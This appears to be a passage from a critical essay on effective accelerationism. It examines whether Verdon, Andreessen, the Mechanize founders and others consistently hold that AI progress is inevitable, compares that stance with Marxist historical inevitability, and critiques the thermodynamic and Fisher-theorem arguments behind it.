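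The *Notes* of 2022 sound similarly certain, but their wording is more cautious. Beff and bayeslord never call the singularity inevitable. They write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy, and specify in brackets that they mean probability. They say higher forms of intelligence will be "statistically favored", and explain the "will of the universe" as a "thermodynamic bias" towards greater and smarter civilisations. A bias makes some outcomes more likely but does not guarantee them. They also describe e/acc as "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process", which suggests trust in an outcome they cannot prove.

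They come closest to calling the process unpreventable when they discuss central control and say that steering a chaotic society accurately is "practically impossible". But a government that cannot steer a technology towards a chosen goal might still be able to halt it. Elsewhere they assume that people could halt the process. They argue that human intelligence would never have emerged if every species among our ancestors had been afraid of the species that branched off from it. By that reasoning, fear could presumably prevent our successors too. They also warn that holding civilisation in a "static equilibrium" would be "a recipe for catastrophic failure", and such a failure could itself prevent a singularity.

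Beff and bayeslord reject the idea that the singularity's timing is fixed, since they want to bring it forward and complain that over-regulation slows progress. They expect the singularity to bring more intelligence, and they expect that intelligence to be conscious, but they do not say what will happen to the people alive at the time.

Hammond nevertheless reads them as treating superhuman AI as "a thermodynamic inevitability", an attractor that draws in any sufficiently advanced civilisation. In his summary, people can either accept the process or try to "freeze technology in amber" and guarantee that civilisation collapses, so superhuman AI is inevitable only for those who do not choose collapse. He also compares the spread of AI to a phase transition, such as water turning to ice, and says that civilisation may be bound to enter a new phase whose exact orientation "isn't predetermined".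 Similarly, when a magnet cools below a certain temperature, its atoms line up with one another, but a weak external magnetic field can determine which way they point.

Andreessen's 2023 manifesto borrows Land's idea of a techno-capital machine but not his fatalism. It describes markets and innovation as a spiral that keeps rising, then calls for deliberate effort to keep it rising. Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" holds that technological progress feeds on itself and so speeds up, but Andreessen wants to ensure that the law is fulfilled, which a law of nature would not require. He fears stagnation. Population growth is slowing and natural resources are limited, so he thinks growth would have no other source if his enemies choked off new technology. On this account, a society can fail by losing the will to develop technology. He promises abundance if it keeps that will, and says little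 about a singularity.

### Verdon and the founders of Mechanize

By 2026 Verdon was using the word "inevitable", which he and bayeslord had avoided. He told Hsu that the "arrow of progress is tied to the arrow of time" and to a generalised second law of thermodynamics, "so it's inevitable". (Under the ordinary second law, the entropy, or disorder, of an isolated system does not decrease, and physicists use this to explain why time seems to run one way.) He also said, "You don't actually have the power to stop progress." He expects some people to alter their genes, others to merge with machines, and some machines to lose all connection with humanity.

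Verdon, when asked about a pause in AI development, said that even if America and China agreed to one, they would secretly carry on because there is too much to gain. He also said that some rebellious group would always keep building, and that to stop it, a government would have to control every computer and watch everyone with a basement.

In the same interview, Verdon describes how people could stop progress. He concedes that a central authority could "in theory" prevent anyone else from building AI by banning all rivals, but he doubts that anyone could enforce this in practice. When Hsu asked what would happen if the doomers won, Verdon imagined a scenario in which people permanently stop progress on Earth: a world government stifles technology, and much later an asteroid wipes out the stunted civilisation because it cannot defend itself.

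He does not think the timing is fixed either. He said that if he had not been optimistic enough to start his company, the kind of chip it makes might not have appeared for another twenty years. He believes that e/acc has so far kept the United States from over-regulating AI, and he tells his followers that the world is "way more steerable than you think". He also thinks the outcome depends on choices, since he expects concentrated AI power to end in tyranny and widely shared AI to end well.

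These remarks can fit together if life somewhere in the universe will inevitably go on capturing more energy, while any particular civilisation might stagnate and die. Verdon says that things tend to get better "on a sufficient timescale", with fluctuations, and that if some people refuse to advance, others will do so and leave them behind. This view leaves open whether people on Earth could stop AI.

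The founders of Mechanize are more direct. Their start-up builds simulated workplaces where AI systems can learn to do jobs, and it aims at "the full automation of the economy". In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that AI agents able to replace human workers completely "will inevitably be created", because they will be so much more useful than tools that merely assist people. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, rather than a captain steering a ship, and argue that barriers "will only delay the inevitable". Their evidence is largely historical and includes the many cases in which people independently invented the same device.

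The essay's comparison to a stream implies that the technology will arrive and that nobody can prevent it, but not when, since a dam can hold back water for a long time. The essay claims that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever it chooses now. Because this leaves the speed open, the essay can also claim that the one real choice is whether to hasten the change or wait for others to begin it. It ends with a job advertisement for people who want to "accelerate the inevitable".

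Their confidence also varies. They start by saying that the course of civilisation "has already been fixed", at least to a first approximation. After discussing nuclear weapons and human cloning, they conclude that giving up a transformative technology altogether "seems to be beyond our capabilities". This conclusion generalises from past cases, so one good counterexample would weaken it. They are sure that machines will take over the work, but say only that the benefits will "likely" far exceed the costs.

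They predict full automation, which does not require a mind better than ours, so their essay supports a singularity in Land's sense more readily than one in Good's. Full automation also need not come soon. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *You Better Mechanize* that the founders believe AGI is relatively far off.

Two replies dispute the essay's determinism. In *Technocalvinism*, whose title alludes to the doctrine of predestination, Drago argues that people can choose to develop some technologies before others, which would mean the order of invention is not fixed. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit admits that humanity is "not currently a very coordinated agent", but thinks it could become one, and that a civilisation with intentions of its own could choose among the possible technologies. If so, what nobody can prevent today might become preventable later. Neither argument rules out the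 machines eventually arriving, because a well-coordinated humanity might still decide to build them.

The table lists these positions. Almost no one holds that the timing is fixed, a view that would conflict with the movement's aim of speeding things up.

| Author | Eventual arrival | Unpreventable | Fixed timing | Fixed outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Yes | Yes | Implied by the "brake failure"; no date | Yes: nothing human survives |
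| Beff and bayeslord, *Notes* | Favoured, not certain | Inconsistent: control fails, yet fear can block progress | No | Smarter, conscious minds; silent on living people |
| Andreessen | Only if people keep pushing; silent on a singularity | No | No | No: abundance or stagnation |
| Verdon, speaking to Hsu | Yes, for progress in general | Inconsistent: nobody can stop it, yet a world government might | No | No: depends on who controls AI |
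| Barnett and colleagues | Yes, for full automation | Yes, with hedges | No: delay is possible | Partly: jobs go, benefits are only "likely" |

### Belief without approval

People outside the movement also talk this way. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) observes that people who describe a passage beyond the human almost always present it as fate, and gives Sam Altman as an example.

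In *The Merge*, published in 2017, five years before e/acc began, Altman wrote that people and machines had already started to combine, through phones that direct our attention and algorithms that no one person understands. He wrote that this "probably cannot be stopped" because scientific advances eventually happen if the laws of physics allow them. That is close to Bostrom's conjecture without its condition, but Altman added his own condition in the next paragraph, writing that superhuman AI is going to happen "unless we destroy ourselves first".

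Altman did not think the outcome was fixed. Humans might work out how to merge successfully with digital intelligence, or they might be its "biological bootloader", a bootloader being the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. He expected the change sooner than most people did, because computing power and the number of AI researchers were growing exponentially. He thought that people probably could not stop it but that it was still worth managing, and he ended by asking for worldwide coordination, which he warned would take time to arrange. He and Musk now speak of the singularity as already under way, but a process that has started may still stop.

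Rich Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by reward. In a talk that Hammond quotes, he called the development of intelligent machines "a near-term inevitability", barring cataclysms, and accepted that they could soon displace us. He said he was less alarmed than many people because he thinks of the machines as our children.

Other believers in inevitability are not pleased about it. *Water Above the Ocean*, by a self-described technological determinist, rejects the Mechanize founders' cheerfulness. It argues that if governments no longer need their citizens' work, citizens will have to rely on their rulers' kindness or on whatever power remains to people who produce nothing of economic value, and that neither is a good bet. Hammond shares much of the e/acc view of physics and takes the risk of extinction seriously because of it, but he denies that what people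 ought to want follows from what the universe tends to do. A reader made the same objection in a comment under the *Notes*, with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that her death is the will of the universe and her nutrients will feed younger organisms.

One could also think that people are able to stop AI but that the harm from doing so would be too great. *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, says that limiting the technology would require surveillance and coercion on an unprecedented scale. It says we will probably "roll the dice" instead, "for now, at least". That is a prediction about what people will accept, and voters might accept more if they became frightened enough.

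People in politics just as often support an outcome without believing it is inevitable, and Andreessen takes this position on technology. He wants growth to accelerate, and he wrote a manifesto for it because he thinks it could stall.

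## Why campaign for something that is coming anyway?

An early e/acc manifesto describes technocapitalism as an engine that "cannot be stopped" and gives the movement's aim as "to maximize the probability of the technocapital singularity". Michelle Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, quotes both phrases. They look odd together, because people don't usually campaign for things that nobody can stop. The puzzle can take the form of a short argument:

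1. If the singularity will come whatever anyone does, effort for or against it makes no difference.
2. Accelerationists make an effort, and they expect it to make a difference.
3. So either they do not believe that the singularity will come whatever anyone does, or they mean something weaker when they call it inevitable.

This objection works against someone who thinks human choices have no effect on the singularity, including when it happens and what results from it. Someone who thinks people can change only the date still has a reason to campaign.

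Saying that the singularity will come is also different from saying that it will come whatever anyone does. A similar puzzle in ancient philosophy, the lazy argument, held that if you are fated to recover from an illness, you need not call a doctor. The Stoic Chrysippus replied that you may be fated to recover by calling one.

The manifesto is consistent when read literally. An engine can run forever without reaching a singularity, and the stated aim of raising the probability of the singularity makes sense only if it might not happen.

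### Cohen's answers for Marxists

Marxists faced the same objection for more than a century. In the *Communist Manifesto* (1848), Marx and Engels called the fall of the bourgeoisie and the victory of the proletariat "equally inevitable". Socialist Studies' *Historical Inevitability* (2024) says critics often use this line against them. But the pamphlet ends by urging the workers of the world to unite, and World Socialist Movement's *Marxism and Inevitability* cites this ending to show that the pamphlet is not fatalistic. The ending shows that Marx and Engels wanted action, but it doesn't explain how calling for action is consistent with believing the outcome is inevitable. In 1995, the British Marxist John Molyneux was still asking how laws of history could leave room for revolutionary activity.

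The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave two answers in "Historical Inevitability and Human Agency in Marxism" (1986). His reading of Marx has a lot in common with e/acc. In a passage that the socialist magazine Left Voice quotes from his book *Karl Marx's Theory of History*, he describes history as fundamentally the growth of human productive power, with societies rising or falling according to whether they help or hinder it. Verdon's view is similar, but with energy capture in place of productive power.

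One of Cohen's answers is that effort may shorten the transition or make it less painful. Marx had written in the preface to *Capital* that a society cannot skip the stages of its development but can "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs". A midwife is useful in this way even though she doesn't decide whether there will be a baby. Cohen returned to this image in his Gifford lecture *Hegel in Marx*, which opens with Rosa Luxemburg's claim that history supplies the solution to a social need along with the need itself. By then he thought the image had done harm, because people who expect history to deliver the solution have little reason to design one. He thought Marxists had given too little thought to how a socialist society would run.

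His other answer is that an outcome may be inevitable because people will predictably work for it. Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022) refers to a footnote in which Cohen says that if Marx thought the revolution inevitable, he thought so because of what rational people were bound to do, not despite it. A farming village, for example, will certainly bring in its harvest because the villagers know they would otherwise go hungry, so the certainty of the harvest is no reason for them to stop working.

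But the harvest would still come in if one villager stayed in bed. A worker might likewise leave the revolution to others, and if enough workers did the same, it would never happen. Levine and Wright (1980) raised a related objection in *Rationality and Class Struggle*, that a class can have every reason to change society and still lack the ability to organise. Jacobin defends Marxism more modestly, arguing that many of its causal claims are about probability rather than necessity.

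Cohen explained how someone could believe that a revolution was inevitable and also fight for it without contradiction. This does not show that the revolution was inevitable, and the one Marx and Engels expected in the most advanced capitalist countries has not come after 178 years.

### Whether the answers work for e/acc

In his 2026 interview with Hsu, Verdon comes close to Marx's point about birth pangs. After listing the forms that future intelligence might take, he says, "It's just where things are gonna go no matter what." He then asks what people can do about it and answers that they can avoid causing "unnecessary suffering on the way there".

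This gives him a reason to act, but not necessarily a reason to accelerate. A quick transition may be more painful than a slow one, and a safety researcher who wants ten more years to make AI less dangerous could also use Cohen's answer. Cohen's worry about the childbirth image applies too, since the *Notes* contain no plan for the people alive during the transition.

The idea that people will predictably do the work fits the view of Mechanize's founders, who think someone will build full automation because it is so useful. Their case is also easier to make than the Marxists', because AI companies pay extremely well, whereas a revolutionary movement could not pay most of its members. The notes to Hsu's episode include an advertisement for Mechanize that offers $300,000 to $500,000 for technical jobs. An engineer who takes one of these jobs helps to build AI whether or not she has thought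 about the fate of civilisation.

But if money is enough to get AI built, the movement must have another purpose. Verdon says he wanted to create a body of opinion strong enough to prevent over-regulation, and that things would have gone badly if nobody had tried. His campaign is therefore aimed at people who might restrict AI, and it is worthwhile only if they could succeed, at least for a while.

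If people could prevent an outcome but won't, it is still preventable. Levine and Wright's objection gives e/acc some support, because the companies building AI are well organised and the people who would like to stop them are scattered across many countries. But that describes politics today, and it could change.

The historian Ellen Meiksins Wood raised another objection to Cohen in her London Review of Books review of his *Why Not Socialism?*. She argues that constant pressure to improve technology is peculiar to capitalism, where producers must cut costs to survive, and is not a general law of history. If she is right, accelerationists have a good reason to defend free markets, since the process they believe in depends on them. They would also have to admit that the process could end if those markets did.

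Verdon gives a further reason for effort that Cohen does not. His slogan "accelerate or die" means partly that people who embrace technology are more likely to pass on their genes and ideas, while those who resist "get faded out". Someone could accept this even if the date and character of the singularity were fixed, because their own choices could still affect whether their genes and ideas survive. Although this is a good reason to join a start-up, it gives people little reason to persuade others to join one.

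### Accelerationists who do not campaign

Around 2017 a group of bloggers adopted Land's view of human agency and called their position unconditional accelerationism, or u/acc. Unlike accelerationists of the left and right, they attached no political goal to acceleration, because they thought no human group could direct it.

Vincent Garton called the result "antipraxis" in a 2017 essay. Praxis is the Marxist word for action guided by theory. Garton thought people could go on pursuing whatever they find good or interesting, as long as they realise that the process mostly serves ends other than their own. Mark Fisher had seen the difficulty in 2008. He contrasted Land, who saw capital as the only agent that mattered, with Alex Williams, who thought capital needed help to become something else, and he asked what form that help would take.

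Unconditional accelerationism (u/acc) avoids the puzzle by not campaigning. This makes it more consistent than e/acc but much less useful to a lobbyist. If nobody can direct the process, regulators can't either, so an unconditional accelerationist has no reason to fear a new AI law or insult its proponents.

### What Verdon thinks people can change

Verdon tells Hsu that people lack the power to stop progress, but he also warns of the opportunity cost of "killing AI in the womb". He seems to mean this literally, because he says he would rather die than let the world government he imagines take control of AI. So he does not think AI on Earth is inevitable, even though he says elsewhere in the interview that he is "at peace" with every path intelligence might take.

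When he says the world is "way more steerable than you think", he is referring to national policy, public opinion and the direction of invention. He says that collective beliefs determine where money and talent go, and that these in turn drive technology. He took up his online character to influence those beliefs. He reasoned that because social media rewarded extreme positions, he needed to take the opposite extreme from the doomers to shift the balance, even if his own views were more moderate. He also claims that his company may have brought its technology forward by twenty years, which implies that the timing is not fixed.

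He does not believe in a fixed outcome either. He tells doomers that if they obsess over catastrophe they are "more likely to make it happen", which would be false if beliefs had no effect on the outcome.

These statements leave only the claim that progress in general will happen eventually, over a very long time. Verdon can consistently believe this and still campaign over what happens on Earth in the next few decades. But then he cannot dismiss a pause on the grounds that progress is inevitable. Supporters of a pause want to stop one kind of AI research on one planet for some years, and a tendency that operates over millions of years doesn't show that they would fail.

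He was still arguing about it in public in April 2026, when he debated Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, on whether AI progress can or should be steered. They spoke on *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*, a podcast episode from Andreessen's firm, a16z.

### Hyperstition

Verdon calls a belief that makes itself true a "hyperstition". Land and the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit coined the word in the 1990s from "hyper" and "superstition". They meant a false belief that, unlike a superstition, becomes true by changing how people behave. William Gibson's fiction about "cyberspace", for instance, gave engineers and investors a picture of something to build.

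The sociologist Robert Merton had described the less mystical version in 1948 as the self-fulfilling prophecy. In his example, a false rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and because no bank keeps all its deposits in cash, the withdrawals cause it to fail.

Verdon explains the effect through the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who holds that brains predict the world and also act to make it fit their predictions. He gives the example of researchers who fear dangerous viruses so much that they study how to make them, until one escapes from a laboratory. He also thinks that threats to bomb data centres could give future machines a reason to fight people. He credits the doomers with creating the present AI industry. He says they described human-level AI so vividly that the heads of the AI laboratories saw a valuable product and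 hired believers to build it. If he is right, the race for AGI resulted in large part from what a few writers happened to imagine.

In each of these cases, fear leads people to do something that brings the danger closer, but fear can also prevent a disaster. Programmers who feared that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 rewrote a great deal of software, and few computers failed. Whether worrying about AI makes catastrophe more likely therefore depends on what the worried people do. Someone who builds a dangerous system to study it may add to the risk, while someone who improves a laboratory's security probably reduces it. Verdon ignores this difference when he advises people to stop thinking about doom.

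### Moore's law and the roadmaps

Moore's law is a more ordinary case of a forecast that helped make itself true. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about once a year and predicted that this would continue for ten years. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years. From the early 1990s American chip companies published shared roadmaps based on this trend, and companies in Europe and Asia later joined them.

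The roadmaps gave a date for each new generation of chips, up to fifteen years ahead. They also listed what every part of the production process would have to achieve by each date, and marked in red the problems nobody yet knew how to solve. The dates and targets mattered because a chip-maker cannot use a new machine for printing circuits until other suppliers have the right chemicals and patterns ready.

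Suppose a new generation needs ten suppliers, and each loses its investment if any other is late. If they all expect the rest to be ready in two years, they all invest now, and the forecast comes true. A four-year forecast would also come true, because they would all wait. Either forecast would look accurate afterwards, though neither result was inevitable.

Moore said in the 1990s that his law had become more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies believed they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace with it. Some tried to move faster. The 1994 roadmap scheduled the 180-nanometre generation for 2001, and the 1997 edition brought it forward to 1999.

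Shared belief in the roadmap did not make all its projections come true, however. In 2001 it projected that processors would run at more than ten gigahertz by about 2010, but they stalled at less than half that speed because faster chips grew too hot. The industry published its last international roadmap of the old kind in 2016. It is hard to say how much the roadmaps sped up progress, because customers would have paid for better chips anyway and we can't rerun the 1990s without the roadmaps.

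Belief in AGI could work in a similar way, since investors who expect it soon are paying for the computers that might produce it. Their spending may make AGI arrive earlier, if it is possible at all, but this is a poor argument that AGI is inevitable. Progress that depends partly on belief may slow when people lose faith, as it did in the 1970s and late 1980s after disappointed funders cut support for AI research.

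### Who gains from saying so

Some critics see talk of inevitability as a sales technique. James O'Sullivan argues in "The Politics of Superintelligence" (Noema, December 2025) that such talk serves those who profit from it. Maréchal describes how, for those who believe superintelligence will solve humanity's problems, building it quickly becomes both a moral duty and "the investment opportunity of a lifetime". She also notes that Musk, whose company raised money on that promise, told the World Economic Forum in 2026 that AI would be smarter than all of humanity combined within five years.

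Mike Brock, a former technology executive, argues in the Techdirt article *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* that inevitability narratives "conveniently serve those already in power". He compares e/acc with Marxists who treated the revolution as certain and neglected debate about the means. If people think a technology is coming anyway, they are less likely to ask whether they want it or who should control it.

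A claim can be true even if the person making it stands to gain from it. In the 2026 interview, Verdon admitted that he was "obviously" biased when he predicted that computers like his own would drive the next wave of AI, but the prediction may still come true. He also suspects self-interest on the other side, among AI companies that he thinks use the fear of catastrophe to obtain regulations that keep out competitors. Profit cannot explain everyone's belief in inevitability, since some believers dread what they think is coming.

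When we can't check a claim, we should trust it less if the person making it has a stake in it. Musk's stake is a good reason to discount a date he gives without an argument. Barnett and his colleagues at Mechanize cite inventions that several people made independently, and their company's business matters much less here because readers can check the history themselves.

Past forecasts are better evidence than motives. Brock points out that Andreessen also promoted Web3, a proposed version of the internet built on cryptocurrency, as civilisation's inevitable future before its markets collapsed. This shows that he can be confident about a technology's future and mistaken, though he could still be right about AI.

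## The argument from thermodynamics

Verdon calls progress inevitable because he thinks it follows from the physics of heat. The *Notes* give the argument in scattered points, which amount to four steps:

1. Matter driven by a source of energy tends to take forms that capture more of that energy and dissipate it, mostly as heat.
2. Life, intelligence and capitalism are forms of this kind.
3. The universe therefore favours ever greater intelligence.
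4. People should therefore help the process along.

Beff and bayeslord attribute the first step to the physicist Jeremy England's idea of "dissipative adaptation", and derive it from the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem". That phrase conflates three results and is not the name of any theorem in physics.

### Three theorems under one name

Students usually learn the second law of thermodynamics as a rule about large objects. Milk stirred into coffee, for example, never separates again. In a system as small as one molecule, random jostling can briefly reverse a process, and physicists use fluctuation theorems to calculate how likely this is.

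A physicist can pull a folded molecule open, then repeat the experiment with the pulling schedule reversed. The molecule stores some of her work as free energy, which can do work later, and dissipates the rest as heat. In 1999 Gavin Crooks proved that the probability of the forward process, divided by the probability of its exact reversal, equals exp(*D*/*kT*). Here *D* is the dissipated work and *kT* is the typical energy of thermal jostling at temperature *T*. A process that dissipates 10 *kT* is about 22,000 times as likely as its reversal.

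Pulling a folded molecule open takes a different amount of work, *W*, each time. The second law sets only a minimum for the average work, equal to the difference in free energy, Δ*F*, between the folded and the open molecule. In 1997, Christopher Jarzynski showed that the average of exp(−*W*/*kT*) over many repetitions of the same pull exactly equals exp(−Δ*F*/*kT*), however fast the pulls are. This relation, the Jarzynski equality, lets experimenters measure Δ*F* even from fast, wasteful pulls.

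The fluctuation-dissipation theorem is older and applies close to equilibrium, whereas living things are far from it. The theorem links how a system responds to a small push with how it fluctuates when left alone. For example, a pollen grain that wanders quickly through water also meets little resistance when dragged. Physicists can derive this theorem from Crooks's by considering small pushes.

Beff and bayeslord conclude from Crooks's theorem that futures that capture energy are exponentially more probable. The theorem does contain an exponential, but it compares the probability of a process with that of its reversal, not with that of a different process. Burning a log dissipates a lot of energy, so the ash and smoke will never turn back into a log. But we can't conclude from this that the log will burn rather than sit in a shed for ten years.

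### England's inequality

England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, applied the same reasoning to things that copy themselves. One bacterium readily becomes two, but two bacteria practically never become one bacterium and the food from which the other grew. A process that runs so reliably in one direction must produce entropy, and England derived a minimum:

*q*/*kT* + Δ*s* ≥ ln(*g*/*δ*)

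In this inequality, *q* is the heat released in making one copy and Δ*s* is the change in the system's internal entropy. *g* is the rate at which each replicator copies itself, and *δ* is the rate at which each reverts to its ingredients. Faster copying and more durable copies both raise the minimum. Because the right-hand side is a logarithm, making the copies ten times as durable adds only about 2.3 to it.

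England (2012), a preprint, works through an example with an RNA molecule that other researchers had evolved in a test tube to copy itself quickly. The number of molecules doubles in one hour, and RNA has a half-life of about four years, or 35,000 hours. The natural logarithm of 35,000 is about 10.5. England ignores the entropy term, which he expects to be negligible here, and multiplies the logarithm by *RT*, the equivalent of *kT* for a mole of molecules (about 0.63 kilocalories in a warm test tube). The minimum heat released is therefore roughly 7 kilocalories per mole. The reaction releases about 10, so the molecule can copy itself at this speed.

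DNA is much more durable, and he takes its half-life to be 30 million years. The logarithm rises to about 26 and the minimum heat to 16 kilocalories per mole, more than the reaction releases. DNA therefore could not copy itself in an hour by this reaction. With 10 kilocalories available, the same formula would allow it to double about once every three and a half years. MIT News presented the result as support for the existing hypothesis that RNA came before DNA.

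In this example, RNA can grow faster on the same fuel because the minimum dissipation needed to copy it is lower. England also treats low energy waste as a sign of a good replicator in his analysis of the bacterium *E. coli*. He estimated that a dividing cell releases less than three times the minimum heat, though the figures in the published version imply a factor of about five. He suggested that a more accurate minimum might show the bacterium to be even better adapted.

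Kolchinsky (2024) disputes the inequality in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, arguing that no replicator can have both of the rates the inequality compares. Suppose a molecule X copies itself from an ingredient A. The exact reverse of copying needs two X molecules to meet, so it speeds up with the square of their number and has no fixed rate per molecule. X might instead turn directly into A on its own. But if most X molecules disappear this way, the laws of thermodynamics require that most also form directly from A without being copied, so X would not be a replicator.

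Real replicators usually decay into something other than their original ingredients. RNA breaks down in water into fragments that lack the energy-rich chemical group those ingredients had. This reaction is separate from copying, and Kolchinsky argues that its speed has no universal connection with the heat that copying releases. England had assumed that RNA breaks down in water faster than it reverts to its ingredients. But in a solution with enough pyrophosphate, a by-product of copying, reversion can take as little as a minute per nucleotide, compared with about four years for breakdown in water.

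Kolchinsky also applies the inequality using the rate at which *E. coli* cells actually die, about one in 2,000 per generation. The minimum falls to 7.6 *kT* per division, less than a cell gets from one molecule of ATP, its chemical fuel. A dividing cell produces tens of billions of times more entropy than that, so the minimum is practically useless. Kolchinsky accepts the fluctuation theorems and the general method, and objects only to this use of them.

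The outcome of this dispute hardly matters for e/acc. If England is right, he has found the least heat that a replicator can release at a given speed of growth. That minimum is no evidence that replicators will grow or that they tend to release more heat than they must, just as the least fuel a car needs to reach Edinburgh is no evidence that anyone will drive there.

### Tests of dissipative adaptation

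England went further in 2015 and proposed dissipative adaptation under that name. *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) explains how he rearranged the fluctuation theorem to show that absorbed work can make one final state more likely than another. This result compares possible futures, as the e/acc argument requires, but the comparison also depends on the energy of each state and on how easily the system can move between it and the starting point. Absorbed work decides the outcome only when those factors are roughly equal for both states or too weak to outweigh it.

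In simulations, driven matter has sometimes organised itself to absorb more energy and sometimes to absorb less. Tal Kachman, Jeremy Owen and England (2017) shook a collection of reacting particles at a fixed frequency. Structures that resonated with the shaking emerged, and the extra energy they absorbed helped to stabilise them. But when Hridesh Kedia, England and two colleagues simulated networks of springs that could each settle at two lengths, the networks adapted to the pattern of shaking by absorbing unusually little energy from it. *Emergence of energy-avoiding and energy-seeking behaviours in nonequilibrium dissipative quantum systems* (2022) reports both kinds of behaviour in quantum models. *Quantum dissipative adaptation* gives England more support. In its model, which has two low-energy states and one excited state, the most organised outcome was the one that had absorbed the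 most work and then released the most heat.

Order can also form with little dissipation. *Low-dissipation self-assembly protocols of active sticky particles* (2022) simulated 750 particles that could swim and stick together, and used an evolutionary search to find the way to get 70% of them into a solid with the least dissipation. The best methods used swimming, which dissipates more, when time was short, but with plenty of time the particles could drift together. Because the search selected for low dissipation, the result is not evidence that nature prefers it, but it does show that particles can form much the same structure with very different amounts of dissipation.

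Chemists study a related process called dissipative self-assembly, in which fuel maintains a structure. *Thermodynamics of large-scale chemical reaction networks* (2025) analyses a model in which fuel produces far more of an assembled molecule than could exist at equilibrium, which unavoidably dissipates some energy. Cells build part of their internal skeleton this way. According to *Negative differential response in chemical reactions* (2018), the yield depends on the speeds of the reactions as well as on dissipation, so chemists could not predict it from dissipation alone.

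There are fewer laboratory tests. Dilip Kondepudi, Bruce Kay and James Dixon (2015) applied a high voltage to metal beads in oil. The beads formed branching chains that moved and rearranged themselves in ways that increased entropy production, much as the e/acc argument predicts. Te Brinke and colleagues (2018) fed chemical fuel to a bacterial protein inside droplets and obtained fibres that grew and divided in two, but they did not test whether fibres that dissipated more energy outcompeted the others. Pavel Chvykov, England and colleagues (2021) found that small robots with flapping arms, left to jostle one another, settled into the regular patterns of movement that disturbed them least. The group's principle, which it called "low rattling", concerns which arrangements are stable, not which capture the most energy.

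Driven matter can therefore organise itself, sometimes by absorbing more energy, but the experiments don't support a general rule that it always will.

### From driven matter to AI on Earth

The first step supports the rest only if a physical law makes driven systems maximise dissipation. Some physicists have proposed one. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) argues that nature favours whichever pathway uses up energy differences fastest, and that this principle forces civilisations to consume more. The principle is a hypothesis that physicists have not derived from the second law. The springs that came to absorb less seem to count against it, at least in its most general form.

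Even if a law determined which state matter ends up in, it would not determine when matter gets there. At room temperature and ordinary pressure, diamond is less stable than graphite, the form of carbon in pencils, but diamonds last for billions of years because their atoms would first have to cross a large energy barrier. Scientists have to work out the speed of a change from the details of each process. England's inequality does contain rates, but if it holds, it sets only a maximum on how fast a replicator can grow for a given amount of heat, which does not predict when anything will happen.

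The second step is partly true. Living things survive by capturing free energy, and companies and data centres need it too. But greater energy capture often doesn't come with greater intelligence. Plants and microbes capture several times as much power by photosynthesis as humanity uses. Brains use a lot of energy, and evolution sometimes reduces the energy a nervous system needs, as it did in cave fish that lost their eyes.

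England's own account of replication raises another difficulty. He points out that the atoms of a bacterium follow the same rules as the atoms of the sugar it eats. A physicist can say that a bacterium copies itself only after an observer has decided which arrangements of atoms count as bacteria, and another observer could sort them differently. Identifying intelligence also depends on such a classification. A theorem about heat and probability applies equally to a thinking machine and a thunderstorm, so an accelerationist needs another reason to expect the machine.

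The third step also moves from matter in general to AI on Earth. Venus has received nearly twice as much sunlight as Earth for over four billion years, and as far as anyone knows it has produced no intelligence. In *Physico-chemical conditions for self-replication*, Sarkar used a computer model of simple chemistry and found that a replicator grew exponentially only when it reacted with just a few kinds of molecule and was copied faster than other reactions used it up. If the universe favours intelligence only where conditions are right, advanced AI is not guaranteed on any particular planet. Verdon's remark that other people will carry on if some refuse is a claim about rivalry, and he would need evidence about rivals to support it.

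### Fisher's theorem

Beff and bayeslord argue that markets adapt better than central planners, citing the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In their version, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, so a society that suppresses variety adapts more slowly.

In the simplest case, a population contains two types in equal numbers, one growing by 2% a year and the other by 4%. The average growth rate is 3%, and each type is one percentage point from it, so the variance is 0.01 squared, or 0.0001. The average growth rate therefore rises by 0.0001 a year at first, from 3% to about 3.01%. If the types grew by 1% and 5% instead, the average would rise four times as fast.

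However, the average in the first population can never pass 4%. As the faster type takes over, the variance shrinks towards zero and the improvement stops. Further improvement needs new variety from mutation or invention, and the theorem gives no rate for either. The theorem also counts only differences that offspring inherit. Fisher's claim was more careful than the one in the *Notes*. His result covers only the change due to natural selection, so a population can satisfy the theorem and still die out. He thought that a worsening environment could cancel the gain.

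Verdon made the same argument to Hsu in 2026, saying "the more you F around, the more you find out." Hsu suggested that the doomers would welcome variety as long as it carried almost no risk of catastrophe. Verdon answered that this is impossible, because eliminating the extreme outcomes also eliminates the unpredictable inventions that change everything.

Fisher's theorem can't settle this, because it describes a population in which fitter types replace the others. Start-ups work that way, since a bad one goes bankrupt and its competitors take its customers. But an experiment that killed everyone would leave no competitors to take over. Someone can therefore consistently want a thousand companies to try different drugs and none of them to release a dangerous virus. Verdon is right that nobody can identify every good idea in advance, and a regulator who forgot this would do harm. How closely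 competition among companies resembles natural selection is partly a question for economists.

### From favoured to good

The fourth step is different in kind because, even if the universe favours greater intelligence, people would still need a reason to help it.

The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley made the classic objection in his lecture "Evolution and Ethics" (1893). Huxley was one of the fiercest defenders of Darwin's theory, but he disagreed with people who wanted to base morality on it. He accepted that moral feelings had evolved, but replied that immoral feelings had evolved too, so the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist does. He argued that evolution might explain how we came to have both kinds of feeling without giving us any new reason to prefer one.

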